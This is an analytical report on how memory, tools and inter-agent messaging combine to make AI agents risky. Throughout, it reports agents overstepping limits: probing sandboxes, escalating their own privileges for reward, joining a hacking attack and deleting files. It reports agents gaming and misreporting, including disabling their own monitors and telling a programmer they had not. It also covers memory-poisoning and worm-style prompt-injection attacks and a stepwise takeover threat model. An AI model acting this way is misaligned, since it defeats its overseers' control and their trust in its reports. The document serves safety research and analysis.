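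By 2026, an attacker could plant a false memory without even talking to the agent. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid text in documents, web pages and code repositories that led assistants to store a false memory about their user. GPT-5.5 stored such memories up to 99.8% of the time and Kimi-K2.6 up to 95%. When an assistant later retrieved one, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model. That range excludes conversations in which the false memory was never retrieved, so the whole attack succeeds less often.

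False memories planted in an agent don't reliably fade. *MemPoison* (2026) planted a memory, ran 10 to 40 rounds of harmless conversation, then tested whether the attack still worked. Its success rate stayed high whether the memory system merged entries, updated them or discarded the less important ones. Merging reduced the attack's success less than it reduced the agent's ordinary accuracy, which fell from 0.93 to 0.81.

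Owners may also see no sign that an agent's memory has been changed. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) describes a run in which an OpenClaw agent based on GPT-5.4 had four unread emails, one of them from an attacker posing as the owner. The agent wrote the attacker's text into the owner's permanent profile. Its summary for the owner covered only the other three emails. The chat window showed only messages, so the owner could not see the change to the profile there.

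The best isolation of memory's own effect comes from Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*. They built 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, some as long as 60 sessions. The attacker's text appears once, at the end of one tool result. Each later session starts with a fresh context window plus whatever the memory system retrieves, and the researchers ignore what the agent does in the session where it first reads the text. Any later effect should therefore have come through memory. (The files and accounts in each simulated workplace also carry over, so an agent that had copied the instruction into a document might come across it there.)

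They measure both the share of sequences in which the agent follows the attacker's aim at least once after the poisoned session and the share of all later sessions in which it does so. If ten sequences each have ten later sessions, and the agent follows the attacker's aim exactly once in each of five sequences, the first measure is 50% and the second is 5%. A paper that reported only one of these figures could make the same attack look severe or trivial.

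All five memory systems that Yang and colleagues tested were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. Tailoring the hostile text to a particular system raised attack success by about 2% to 31%. They also found that an agent that obeys a planted instruction may save a record of having done so, and that this record contains the instruction. Deleting the original entry leaves these copies in place.

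### Forgotten rules

An agent can cause harm without an attacker if it loses its own instructions, as the OpenClaw agent did when it deleted emails after compaction. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this kind of accident on seven models. An agent received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, did a long stretch of harmless work, and was then asked to do what the rule forbade. A program checked the agent's last tool call for the forbidden effect, so the result didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

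No model broke a rule when the whole history was visible. After the history was compacted into a summary once, the models broke rules in 30% of episodes. Agents that had never received a rule took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes, so compaction eliminated nearly two-thirds of the rule's benefit. Violations occurred in 38% of cases where the summary omitted the rule and in none where the summary kept it.

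Violation rates ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. GLM-5.1 scored well because of the summaries it wrote. When Chen gave it summaries written by DeepSeek's model, its violation rate rose from 7% to 53% on a subset of the tasks. An owner who chose an agent for its reliability could lose that reliability by using a different model to compress the agent's history.

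After compaction, violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules that a model would not follow without being told, such as a spending limit or a requirement to write in English. They rose by only 6 points for rules against actions that models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a live database. A rule in the system message, the standing text that many frameworks do not compact, survived every time. The 30% figure also reflects very short summaries. In a separate test, violations fell from 28% to 7% when the summary limit was raised from 15 words to 300.

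The same loss occurs in longer, more realistic work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) gave coding agents three rules and found about one missing after the first compaction and two after the tenth. In real sessions between programmers and agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Task scores hardly changed for the two models with the largest context windows, so a developer who checked only the scores would miss the problem. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) presents another benchmark for this failure and warns that it can lead agents to disclose information or skip checks despite the user's explicit instructions.

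The effect of more memory on risk therefore depends on what the agent retains. Retaining a planted instruction makes an agent more dangerous, while retaining its owner's rules makes it safer. Experimenters who compare agents with and without memory have to specify what the memory contains, or the two effects may cancel out and look like no effect.

### What changes when a model can act

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that tools turn a model's mistakes into changes in the world. A misunderstanding that would have produced a wrong sentence can instead alter a record or someone's permissions. Tools plainly make mistakes more severe, and this hardly needs an experiment. It is less obvious that tools would also change what a model is willing to do.

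Agents seem more prone to unsafe behaviour than the models they run on. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) cites three studies from 2025 that found this. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar et al., 2025) made the comparison directly and found that models that refused harmful requests as chatbots often went ahead with them when they controlled a browser. Training a model to refuse in conversation may not prepare it to refuse when it is using a browser.

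Most work on tools doesn't compare the same models with and without them. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) covers 40 benchmarks and reports some of their main results. In one benchmark, GPT-4o with tools completed 48% to 55% of harmful tasks without any trick to bypass its safeguards. In another, the safest agent made tool-related errors 23.9% of the time. These models are now old, and the figures don't show how often they would have helped with the same tasks in text alone.

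People are also approving fewer individual actions themselves. Willison reports that Anthropic has since made automatic approval ("auto mode") the default in Claude Code on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Laboratory experiments in which a person approves each step may therefore be a poor guide to how people now use the product.

### Messages that spread, persuade and collude

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated a self-spreading prompt, Morris II, in *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024). They built email assistants that stored incoming mail in a searchable database and used it to write replies. A hostile email led one assistant to repeat the email's text in its outgoing mail, and another assistant could then store that text and do the same. The worm used persistent memory to keep the text, a tool to send it, and communication between agents to reach the next assistant. But the researchers built the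 assistants themselves, and their demonstration does not measure how fast such text would spread among the varied agents of an open network.

Messages can mislead agents without any hostile instruction. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, gave models reasoning problems along with wrong answers from other agents, and the models tended to conform. Conformity depended on the size of the majority and the length of the group's history together. In one version, the other agents had been right in earlier discussions and then agreed on a wrong answer. An agent without a record of those discussions would have had less reason to trust the other agents, so memory can affect how much influence a message has.

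AI agents may be able to collude without exchanging messages. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms. The agents could see past prices and profits and keep notes for themselves, but they could not write to each other. They still settled on prices above the competitive level. It was apparently enough that each agent could observe how its rival responded to a price change. A ban on communication between pricing agents would not cover this case.

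### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* combined memory, tools and messaging in a live experiment in early 2026. The researchers ran six OpenClaw agents around the clock, each on its own virtual machine with email, files, a command line and the chat service Discord. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty participants then tried to cause failures.

One attack involved all three features. A researcher persuaded Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to help write a "constitution" for the group's chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the researcher could still edit it and later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways. When the researcher told Ash to check what day it was, Ash tried to talk another agent into shutting down. Ash also removed people from the server to enforce a list of banned members.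 Unprompted, it sent the link to another agent and explained what the document was for. The case report does not mention any other agent then obeying the document, so the attack is better evidence that hostile rules can reach other agents than that they can keep spreading from agent to agent.

In another case, a researcher asked Ash and an agent called Flux to keep replying to each other. They continued for at least nine days and designed a procedure for coordinating agents. Without being asked, they also set up a background job on the owner's server that checked for new messages indefinitely. The exchange used only about 60,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models process), which is less text than many novels contain.

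Messages also made some agents safer. An agent called Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, while another, Mira, complied. When they later compared notes, Doug warned that the researcher was probing their systems, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy. Conferring was less useful when a researcher emailed both of them, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor controlled the owner's Discord account. They rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking that same Discord account, and each took the other's agreement as confirmation.

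Missing memory caused one of the worst failures. A researcher changed his display name to that of Ash's owner, and Ash noticed that the name didn't match the account because it had seen the account before. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier attempt. Ash accepted the false identity and deleted the files that held its memories and instructions.

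At least seven of the eleven main cases in *Agents of Chaos* needed only one agent and a person. For example, an agent called Ash disabled its owner's email client to protect a stranger's secret, and another, Jarvis, handed over an email containing a Social Security number after refusing a direct request for the number. The agents also made little use of their independence. People started most of the agents' actions, the scheduler often failed, and the agents tended to ask for instructions even when told to act on their own. The study was not designed to estimate failure rates, and it also records five kinds of attack that failed. In one of them, an agent refused more than 14 variations of a request involving false claims of authority.

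### When more agents do worse

On many tasks, however, a group of agents performs worse than a single agent. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) identifies 14 types of failure across seven frameworks. Some failures came from badly specified roles and some from poor checking of the final result. Others arose between the agents, which withheld information, ignored each other's input or lost track of the conversation.

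*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) measured the benefits and drawbacks of using several agents by comparing a single agent with four ways of organising a group. The study tested 180 configurations across three families of models. It kept tools and computing budgets the same, so the groups could not do better just by using more computation.

The results depended on the task. On financial analysis, which can be divided into separate parts, a group of agents with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Agents that worked in parallel without communicating amplified errors 17.2 times relative to a single agent, compared with 4.4 times for groups with a coordinator. Communication reduced the spread of errors here because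 the coordinator could check the work before passing it on.

Adding agents also helped less when a single agent already performed well, and tended to bring little benefit or make results worse once one agent succeeded on about 45% of tasks. That threshold comes from 2025 models and may have changed since, but the finding counts against the assumption that better models will automatically make agent networks more powerful.

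Poor performance offers some protection, since a group of agents that can't finish a report will probably struggle to run a long attack. It offers less protection against a search for weaknesses in a large system, which resembles the financial task more than the planning one because hundreds of agents can try different approaches at once and only one has to succeed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wasted much of their effort and still got in. A group may also do badly at its assigned task and still cause harm, for example if one of its members deletes a database.

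### An experiment with eight groups

None of these studies varies memory, tools and messages independently. Yang and colleagues add a planted memory to agents that always have tools. Kim and colleagues change the communication between agents that also have tools. Morris II and *Agents of Chaos* include all three at once. The studies use different models, tasks and definitions of failure, so their results cannot be combined to find the effect of the three together.

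A direct test would need the eight groups described at the beginning and could take place in a simulated company. In each run, five agents handle invoices over ten sessions. Their standing rule is to confirm any change to a supplier's bank details by telephone, and one invoice contains false details and a request to skip the call. A run counts as harmful if money reaches the false account. Agents without tools write recommendations for a scripted clerk, who carries them out. Without the clerk, these agents could never cause a payment, and tools would look essential only because of how the experimenters defined harm.

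The figures below are invented and show how to read the results.

| Features | Harmful runs per 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Memory | 6 |
| Tools | 10 |
| Messages | 5 |
| Memory and tools | 18 |
| Memory and messages | 8 |
| Tools and messages | 13 |
| All three | 30 |

Compared with agents that have none of the features, memory alone adds 2 harmful runs, tools alone add 6 and messages alone add 1, for a total of 9. All three together add 26, which is 17 more than the sum of their separate effects. The combined effect is also larger than a stricter comparison predicts. If each feature multiplied the risk by the same factor whatever else was present, agents with all three would have about 19 harmful runs instead of 30.

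The groups with two features show where the excess comes from. For memory and tools it is

18 − 6 − 10 + 4 = 6.

The same calculation gives 1 extra harmful run for memory and messages and 2 for tools and messages. The pairs therefore account for 9 of the 17 extra harmful runs. The other 8 appear only when all three features are present: that group had 30 harmful runs, compared with the 22 expected if the pairs explained the whole excess.

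Keeping the groups separate would be the hardest part. To stop agents from using files as improvised memories or message boards, the experimenters would have to give each agent its own copy of the company's files and restore those files after every session. Agents without messages should still run in teams of five with the same total budget, or the effect of extra attempts might be mistaken for the effect of communication. Agents without memory could receive irrelevant notes of the same length, since a fuller context window might change their behaviour.

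The test would also have to be large. With 100 runs in each group, the margin of error on the final 8 would be about 17 either way, so the true value could easily be zero. Reducing the margin to 5 would take about 1,200 runs per group, or more than 9,000 in all, each with a team of agents.

Even then, a clear result from one simulated company might not hold elsewhere. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks and found no sign that the benchmarks ranked them alike. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). The experimenters would therefore need to repeat all eight groups with other tasks and kinds of harm, including some with no attacker.

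## Is the cause the combination, or the model and its situation?

All eight groups in that experiment would use the same model and do the same job. A sceptic could object that this design holds constant the factors that determine the danger: how capable the model is, what it is disposed to do and what situation its operators put it in. On this view, notes, tools and messages are ordinary software, like the computers and telephones in an office, which nobody blames when an employee commits fraud. They would be present in a catastrophe because almost every useful agent has them.

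Researchers can test this objection by comparing different models with roughly the same features, or by comparing the same model under different tasks or instructions.

### The same features with a weaker model

AutoGPT already had all three features in the spring of 2023. It could search the web, write files and run code, it kept searchable notes, and it could start other agents and send them messages. Users hoped it would do market research or run a small business, but it tended to repeat searches, or to keep planning without finishing anything, until the user stopped it.

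In April 2023 an anonymous user set up a version of Auto-GPT called ChaosGPT and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. It looked up powerful weapons online, tried to enlist another agent, which refused, and posted about its plans on Twitter. Even with a hostile goal added to persistent memory, tool use and inter-agent communication, the agent achieved nothing, because the model could not carry out a plan of any length.

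Models have since become far more capable. METR measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, the best model available to AutoGPT's first users. By May 2026, METR's chart showed at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, more than 270 times as long. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring lengths above 16 hours.

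Judgements about what agents cannot do have quickly become outdated. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the February edition of the *International AI Safety Report* that agents reliably failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. Five months later, some of OpenAI's agents worked for days and organised hundreds of others.

AutoGPT is an imperfect comparison because the features have improved along with the models. Most AutoGPT users had a context window of about 8,000 tokens at best, whereas the transcripts of the July agents often ran to many millions. Developers have also trained newer models to use tools and manage long tasks. Better features therefore account for some of the progress since 2023.

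Comparisons between current models largely avoid this problem. In AISI's July tests, nearly all the runs with unsanctioned actions used Mythos 5. AISI later ran a simulation in which agents could attack targets outside their task by corrupting software that others install. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). It is unclear from these figures whether Astra was more able to attack, more willing, or both.

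The three features are not enough to make an agent dangerous. But AutoGPT's failure is also what one would expect if the features multiplied a model's abilities, because the model it used had very little ability to begin with.

### Impossible tasks

OpenAI's analysis of the July attack comes closer to holding the model fixed. Nearly all the attackers ran on one research model, and all of them were doing the same kind of test, though with different tasks and budgets. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved were only 22% of the 898 in the test but 93% of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

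(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

The agents did not choose their tasks, so the gap seems to be an effect of the situation and is very unlikely to come from some agents being more inclined to cheat than others.

Wijk and colleagues explain how an impossible task could lead an agent to the board. The agent searches widely for a way to cheat. Because its task concerns a flaw in an existing software package, it often thinks of downloading another version or looking for instructions online. Both lead it to Artifactory, where it notices the other agents. OpenAI had asked the researchers to examine whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour.

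ExploitGym's creators put the share of impossible targets higher, at 30% to 40%. Both estimates could be right, because "impossible" here means nobody can use the intended flaw to get the flag. A model might sometimes have got the flag another way, and OpenAI would then count the task as solved.

The 93% figure provides a lot of evidence about what drove agents to the board but very little about how the board then affected them. Without other agents to talk to, an agent with an impossible task might still have broken out, or used up its budget on useless attempts.

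### Perseverance as a rival explanation

An agent looks for other routes only if it keeps working after the ordinary ones fail. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task. It also varied how many reasoning tokens (the text a model produces while working out what to do) agents could use, with some limits far higher than its customers can buy. Agents with higher limits were more likely to probe their sandboxes and join the board.

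Perseverance might therefore explain much of what looks like the effect of memory or messages between agents. It would also fit other incidents, such as the Medicare break-in, in which an agent tried another website after being refused by one, and the probing of Epoch AI's site by agents told never to give up.

But a longer run also gives an agent more chances to find the board by accident. If an agent has a 1% chance of finding it in any given hour, its chance is about 10% after ten hours and about 40% after fifty, even though its inclination to misbehave has not changed. OpenAI makes the stronger claim that agents often turned to more forbidden methods as they went on. The rise in participation is consistent with that claim but does not establish it.

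The value of perseverance also depends partly on memory. AutoGPT agents, too, kept going until someone stopped them, but they went in circles. An agent still working on the third day benefits from perseverance only if it has some record of what failed on the first, whether in its context window, a summary or a file.

The difference between the two models in the attack hints that disposition mattered. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but trained to improve perseverance and collaboration between agents. Sol produced 122 (about 10%) of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI selected because the agents had used the main board, but Wijk and colleagues estimate that it accounted for about 5% of the attackers. If both figures are right, a Sol agent on the board was roughly half as likely to join the attack as a research-model agent. Training would be a more natural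 explanation than size, but the Sol agents may also have had smaller budgets or arrived at a different time.

### What training rewarded

OpenAI reviewed millions of records from earlier training and test runs to find out where the behaviour came from. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site, but the interface had no setting for the time. The agent discovered that its browser ran with full administrator rights and used the browser to give itself the same rights. It then changed the time and received a reward. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model.

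Training also rewarded improvised messages. OpenAI teaches its models to divide work among subagents through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents in training found other ways to communicate when that tool was switched off, and the rewards they earned reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI believes the models had learned from the official tool that cooperation was rewarded, and generalised from it.

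During one training run, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents were not meant to have, rose sharply. Anyone who monitored only the number of messages would have missed this increase.

These findings support the sceptic's view, because they indicate that the research model was already disposed to use unofficial channels before the July test began. But the model developed that disposition in an environment where agents had tools and places to leave notes. It trained while Artifactory served as an unintended message board and route to the internet, and it could not have earned rewards for using such a channel if none had existed.

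Comparing the same trained model with and without these features misses the effects they had during training. If training with a shared memory store makes a model more willing to cooperate in secret, the resulting harm will look like an effect of the model's disposition, whether or not the store is still there.

### A fall to under 1%

OpenAI's best evidence for the sceptic comes from a test it created after the attack. The test measures how often a model compromises computer systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI compared the short, generic instructions it uses for research models with the agent framework and instructions of its commercial products. In preliminary experiments, switching to the product settings could cut the rate to less than 1% of its original level. For example, a rate of 500 runs in 10,000 would fall to fewer than five.

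OpenAI's report identifies this framework in one passage as the one for Codex, its coding agent, and in another as the ChatGPT framework. The Codex framework provides notes, tools and subagents, so if the first passage is correct, all three features can be available in a framework whose agents rarely misbehave in this way.

OpenAI changed the framework and the instructions together, so the improvement may have come from an instruction to stay within bounds, different tools, or something else. OpenAI does not name the model it tested, and by 25 July it had stopped running the research model behind most of the attack. It also does not say whether the agents in the new test had a place to leave messages for one another. Its phrase "can fall" suggests a best case rather than an average.

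These results come from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate training or safeguards, so their work provides no independent check on these results.

### Features as multipliers

OpenAI describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, perseverance over long periods, and messages that led other models away from their goals. It therefore names inter-agent communication as a cause, alongside the model and its situation. It is doubtful that the combination was rare, because several researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had generally tended to create and use improvised message boards since at least May.

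One agent's reasoning shows the same mixture. After acknowledging that the attack was outside its intended scope, the agent continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The impossible task is part of the agent's situation, while the appeal to peers depends on having seen what other agents were doing.

Other agents were a common reason for joining the attack, but not the main one. In Wijk and colleagues' sample of 100 attackers, an AI system labelled each agent's motives, of which there could be several. It found that 89 hoped to find a solution or records of other attempts, 25 were motivated by an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully. They also found an agent that judged the attack malicious and refused to take part, so access to the board and the same kind of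 task did not determine what every agent did.

Messages can make an attack much larger without making any agent more likely to start one. Suppose 20,000 agents are running and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an attack on its own. About 20 would do so. If better instructions reduce each agent's chance to 1 in 100,000, the expected number of attacks falls to 0.2, but there is still an 18% chance that at least one agent starts an attack.

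If one agent goes rogue, the operator has only that agent to deal with when the agents are isolated, but may have hundreds when they share a board and most readers join in, as they did in July. Running 200,000 agents would raise the chance of at least one going rogue to 86%, even with the better instructions.

These numbers are invented. Better instructions would probably also make agents less willing to join an attack that another agent had started. But a low propensity offers less protection in a large, connected group than in a single agent. A test that runs agents one at a time can therefore measure the propensity accurately but give little information about the size of the harm.

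### How two accounts divide the causes

Researchers who study loss of control over AI generally don't attribute it to a single cause. Bengio and colleagues name three factors that would have to be present: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the AI an opportunity. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, draws a closely matching distinction between "intrinsic" factors, which belong to the AI system, and "extrinsic" ones, which depend on how people deploy it.

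| Question | Bengio and colleagues | Stix and colleagues | Example from July |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Capabilities | Capabilities (intrinsic) | Find unknown flaws in software |
| What is it inclined to do? | Propensity | Propensities (intrinsic) | Keep trying by forbidden means |
| Where do people use it? | Criticality of the environment | Deployment context (extrinsic) | A hacking test with impossible tasks |
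| What can it reach? | Access | Affordances (extrinsic) | A command line and Artifactory |
| What may it do? | Permissions | Permissions (extrinsic) | Write files with a shared login |

Their agreement is not independent confirmation, because Charlotte Stix also belonged to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report*.

Neither account treats memory, tools and messages as a unit. Tools fall under access or affordances, and Bengio and colleagues list communication with other systems among an agent's permissions. Memory is harder to classify. Stix and colleagues use a definition of an AI system that includes the databases it searches for information, so an agent's own notes would count as part of the system, while a note that another agent left in Artifactory would more naturally belong to the environment. An agent might still act on both kinds of note in the same way.

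Accounts differ on whether a harmful propensity is necessary. Stix and colleagues argue that society may reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough capabilities, resources, affordances and permissions to cause a loss of control. Loss of control would still require a trigger, which could be misalignment (a system pursuing goals its developers or users did not intend) or a malfunction. The OpenClaw agent that deleted emails after losing an instruction is a very small example of a malfunction. If Stix and colleagues are right, training models to have good intentions would not remove all the danger of giving them broad powers.

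Stix and colleagues concentrate on deployment conditions because they think current understanding of capabilities and propensities is too limited. This practical reason does not imply that deployment conditions matter most. They also warn that advanced systems might manipulate people into granting them more affordances and permissions. An agent's environment would then depend partly on its own abilities, and intrinsic and extrinsic causes could no longer be cleanly separated.

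### What the comparisons can separate

Something like that happened in July, though without any need to manipulate people. OpenAI's agents had to build their own memory and messaging, whereas AutoGPT's developers gave their agents both, but the agents could do little with them. This suggests that capability comes first and that a sufficiently capable model with tools may acquire the other two features on its own. OpenAI's agents also put a great deal of work into building and maintaining these features, which suggests that the features are valuable to such a model. The agents could have been wrong about that value, as they were about the scorer.

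The evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that the three features produce the danger regardless of the model. The sceptic's claim that the features hardly matter goes well beyond the evidence, because none of these comparisons removed one feature while keeping the model, task and instructions the same. Comparisons between models also don't separate capability from propensity, since a newer model usually differs in both.

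A laboratory could separate some of these causes by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a shared store that agents can write to and one without. It would then test each copy with and without a message board. If the copy trained with the store misbehaved more than the other even without a board, training with the store would have changed the model's disposition. If both copies misbehaved more with the board, messages would also be adding to the risk during use. Only a company that trains such models could run this test at the scale of the July attack, and no company has published such a test.

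## By what routes could the combination lead to catastrophe?

Even a clear result from such a test would concern agents that break rules, which falls far short of mass death or the loss of a country's power supply. The attack on Hugging Face, the largest agent incident documented so far, killed nobody, though the company had to wipe and rebuild one of its core machine clusters, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*. Two ordinary malware attacks in 2017 did much more harm, but neither was a catastrophe in the sense used here. The WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems and NotPetya caused more than $10 billion of damage, according to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026).

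Anyone who thinks memory, tools and messages could lead to a catastrophe therefore has to explain how. Four possible routes are worth examining in detail: a hidden group of agents that takes control of an AI company, an infection that spreads between agents, a coordinated attack on infrastructure, and a mistake that many agents make at once.

### A hidden deployment that shapes later models

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the July attack, published a personal essay the week their report came out. She wrote that, compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. She was judging distance by how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their goals were and how much they deceived, not estimating the probability of a takeover. The second half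 of that distance could be much harder to cover than the first.

Her argument has five steps.

| Step | Features it uses | What else it needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents start more agents that no human launched | Tools | Permission to launch agents; spare computing power | METR thought a small version plausible in early 2026 |
| The new agents stay hidden | Tools, to change logs and alerts; messages, to agree on keeping quiet | Attention to what humans might notice | Single agents have weakened monitors |
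| Newer models join, or the agents alter their training | Shared notes or messages; tools | Access to training systems | A second model used what the July agents left behind |
| The group controls the company's AI development | Memory, to outlast many generations of agents | Staff who hand over work without checking it | None |
| The group takes power from governments | Probably all three | Governments and armies that depend on AI | None |

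Cotra thinks the July agents lacked the permissions for the first step. Each had a fixed task and budget, and if one had found an easy way to launch more agents, it would probably have posted the method on the board. The agents that gained administrator rights at OpenAI on 19 July may have had those permissions.

METR, where Cotra works, had already looked at this step. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its first Frontier Risk Report, which studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. However, Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) quotes METR's judgement that the agents of February and March 2026 could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active company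 investigation, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

Cotra's forecast concerns the gap between those two findings. She expects that leading agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment by about the end of February 2027. One reader of her essay listed possible takeover mechanisms, including advanced nanotechnology, a robot coup and a biological weapon, and objected that most would not be available within six months. After Cotra expanded the essay on 30 August, another reader replied that the six months applied only to the first stage. That fits Cotra's later interview, in which she says that the difficulty depends on each company's security and that she lacks the expertise and visibility to assess it fully.

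People disagree most about the second step, staying hidden. The July agents barely thought about humans, and the agents of 19 July were so conspicuous after gaining administrator rights that OpenAI's security staff soon shut them down. Cotra calls this lack of interest in humans one of the most important mitigating factors, but she suspects it was fragile. The agents set out to fool an automated scorer because they had read about one. She thinks that if they had read that people would check their records, they might have monitored staff messages and kept quiet when someone seemed suspicious, which would have been no harder than what they did. Nobody can test this on the same agents, because OpenAI has shut down the main model involved.

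AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* draws a more reassuring lesson from the Hugging Face attack. It argues that known security methods would have prevented the attack, and that the public learned about rogue agents while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. On this view, dangerous abilities arrive gradually enough for companies and governments to respond. But the essay accepts that controlling more capable agents remains an unsolved problem, and that security will keep pace only with enough investment. Its disagreement with Cotra is therefore mostly about whether companies will do this work in time.

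Known incidents may understate how well agents can hide, because a well-hidden deployment would not appear among them. Thorbecke's *Rogue Chinese AI really wants to go to the zoo* describes a fleet of agents that a group of hobbyists found on Tencent's cloud platform. The agents were trying to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use, and had probed protected systems at a mapping service. The hobbyists found no evidence that the agents had accessed private systems or coordinated in real time, but they suspected that other fleets remained undiscovered on the internet.

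Some evidence since Cotra's essay supports her second step. On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that two agents doing internal coding work had weakened its monitoring. The Standard's *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that on 3 October one of them suppressed automatic security alerts because it thought an instruction not to send Slack messages also applied to the alerts. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it had not. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety monitors* adds that outside researchers found agents erasing records, or making them inaccessible, to hide their hacking.

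No one has reported that any of these agents was protecting a rogue deployment. OpenAI did not rate the two October cases among its most severe, and it is still testing whether its models tend to avoid being monitored. But a company that relies on monitoring to find a hidden deployment needs to know why its agents switch monitors off, and OpenAI says it does not yet have a satisfying explanation.

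The third step would turn an incident into something lasting. Companies train new models every few weeks, and a hidden group of agents could contact each new model with instructions for joining. Something similar has already happened by accident, when a shared store passed an unfinished project from one model to another. The agents of 19 July ran on a different model from the Hugging Face attackers, but they built on the attackers' work and managed to load altered versions of their target programs, which the first group had not been seen to do.

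A hidden group of agents could also poison a new model's training data to make the model loyal to the group. They would need tools and access to the data. They would not need messages to instruct the new model, because the training would do that, or notes to preserve its loyalty, because its weights would store it. A single agent with the right access might manage it. Memory and messages would make Cotra's route much easier, particularly for the hundreds or thousands of rogue agents she has in mind, but it is hard to show that they are necessary.

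Cotra's fourth and fifth steps are forecasts about how people will act. Staff would have to keep delegating work to AI systems while a hidden group gained influence, and governments and armies would have to become dependent on those systems. This delegation is well under way, but companies can interrupt it. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced in September that it would pause training of its most advanced models. Cotra grants that slower progress would give humans more chances to notice a rogue deployment, though she doubts that twice as much time would guarantee that they noticed.

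Paul Christiano, a researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a similar account in three lectures in November. According to the introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), the July attack followed almost the same arc as a takeover attempt would, but lacked two escalations: seeing humans as obstacles and aiming to take over completely. Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, though he says that no quantitative model or comparable past event supports any particular number.

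A second figure attached to Christiano appears in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (TheZvi, 2026), which quotes Patel's summary that there is a one-in-three chance, without any slowdown, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. This is only the chance that such a system exists, and an overthrow would also require the system to attempt one. Both escalations in Christiano's account are changes in the agents' goals, which an owner could not produce or prevent simply by adding or removing a memory file.

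### A compromise that spreads from agent to agent

The second route starts with one agent that reads hostile text, stores it and passes it on. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes hostile text that gets an agent to write instructions into a settings file that its framework loads at the start of every session. One instruction restores the infection each time, and another tells the agent to include the whole text in its posts on shared channels. If a second agent resists, the first can try again later with different wording. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) points out that the traditional security concern, that someone who reads a file will learn a secret, misses this risk because an agent that reads a file may change its behaviour.

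Whether such an infection dies out depends on how many other agents each infected agent infects. On average,

secondary infections = contacts per day × chance of transmission per contact × days the infection lasts.

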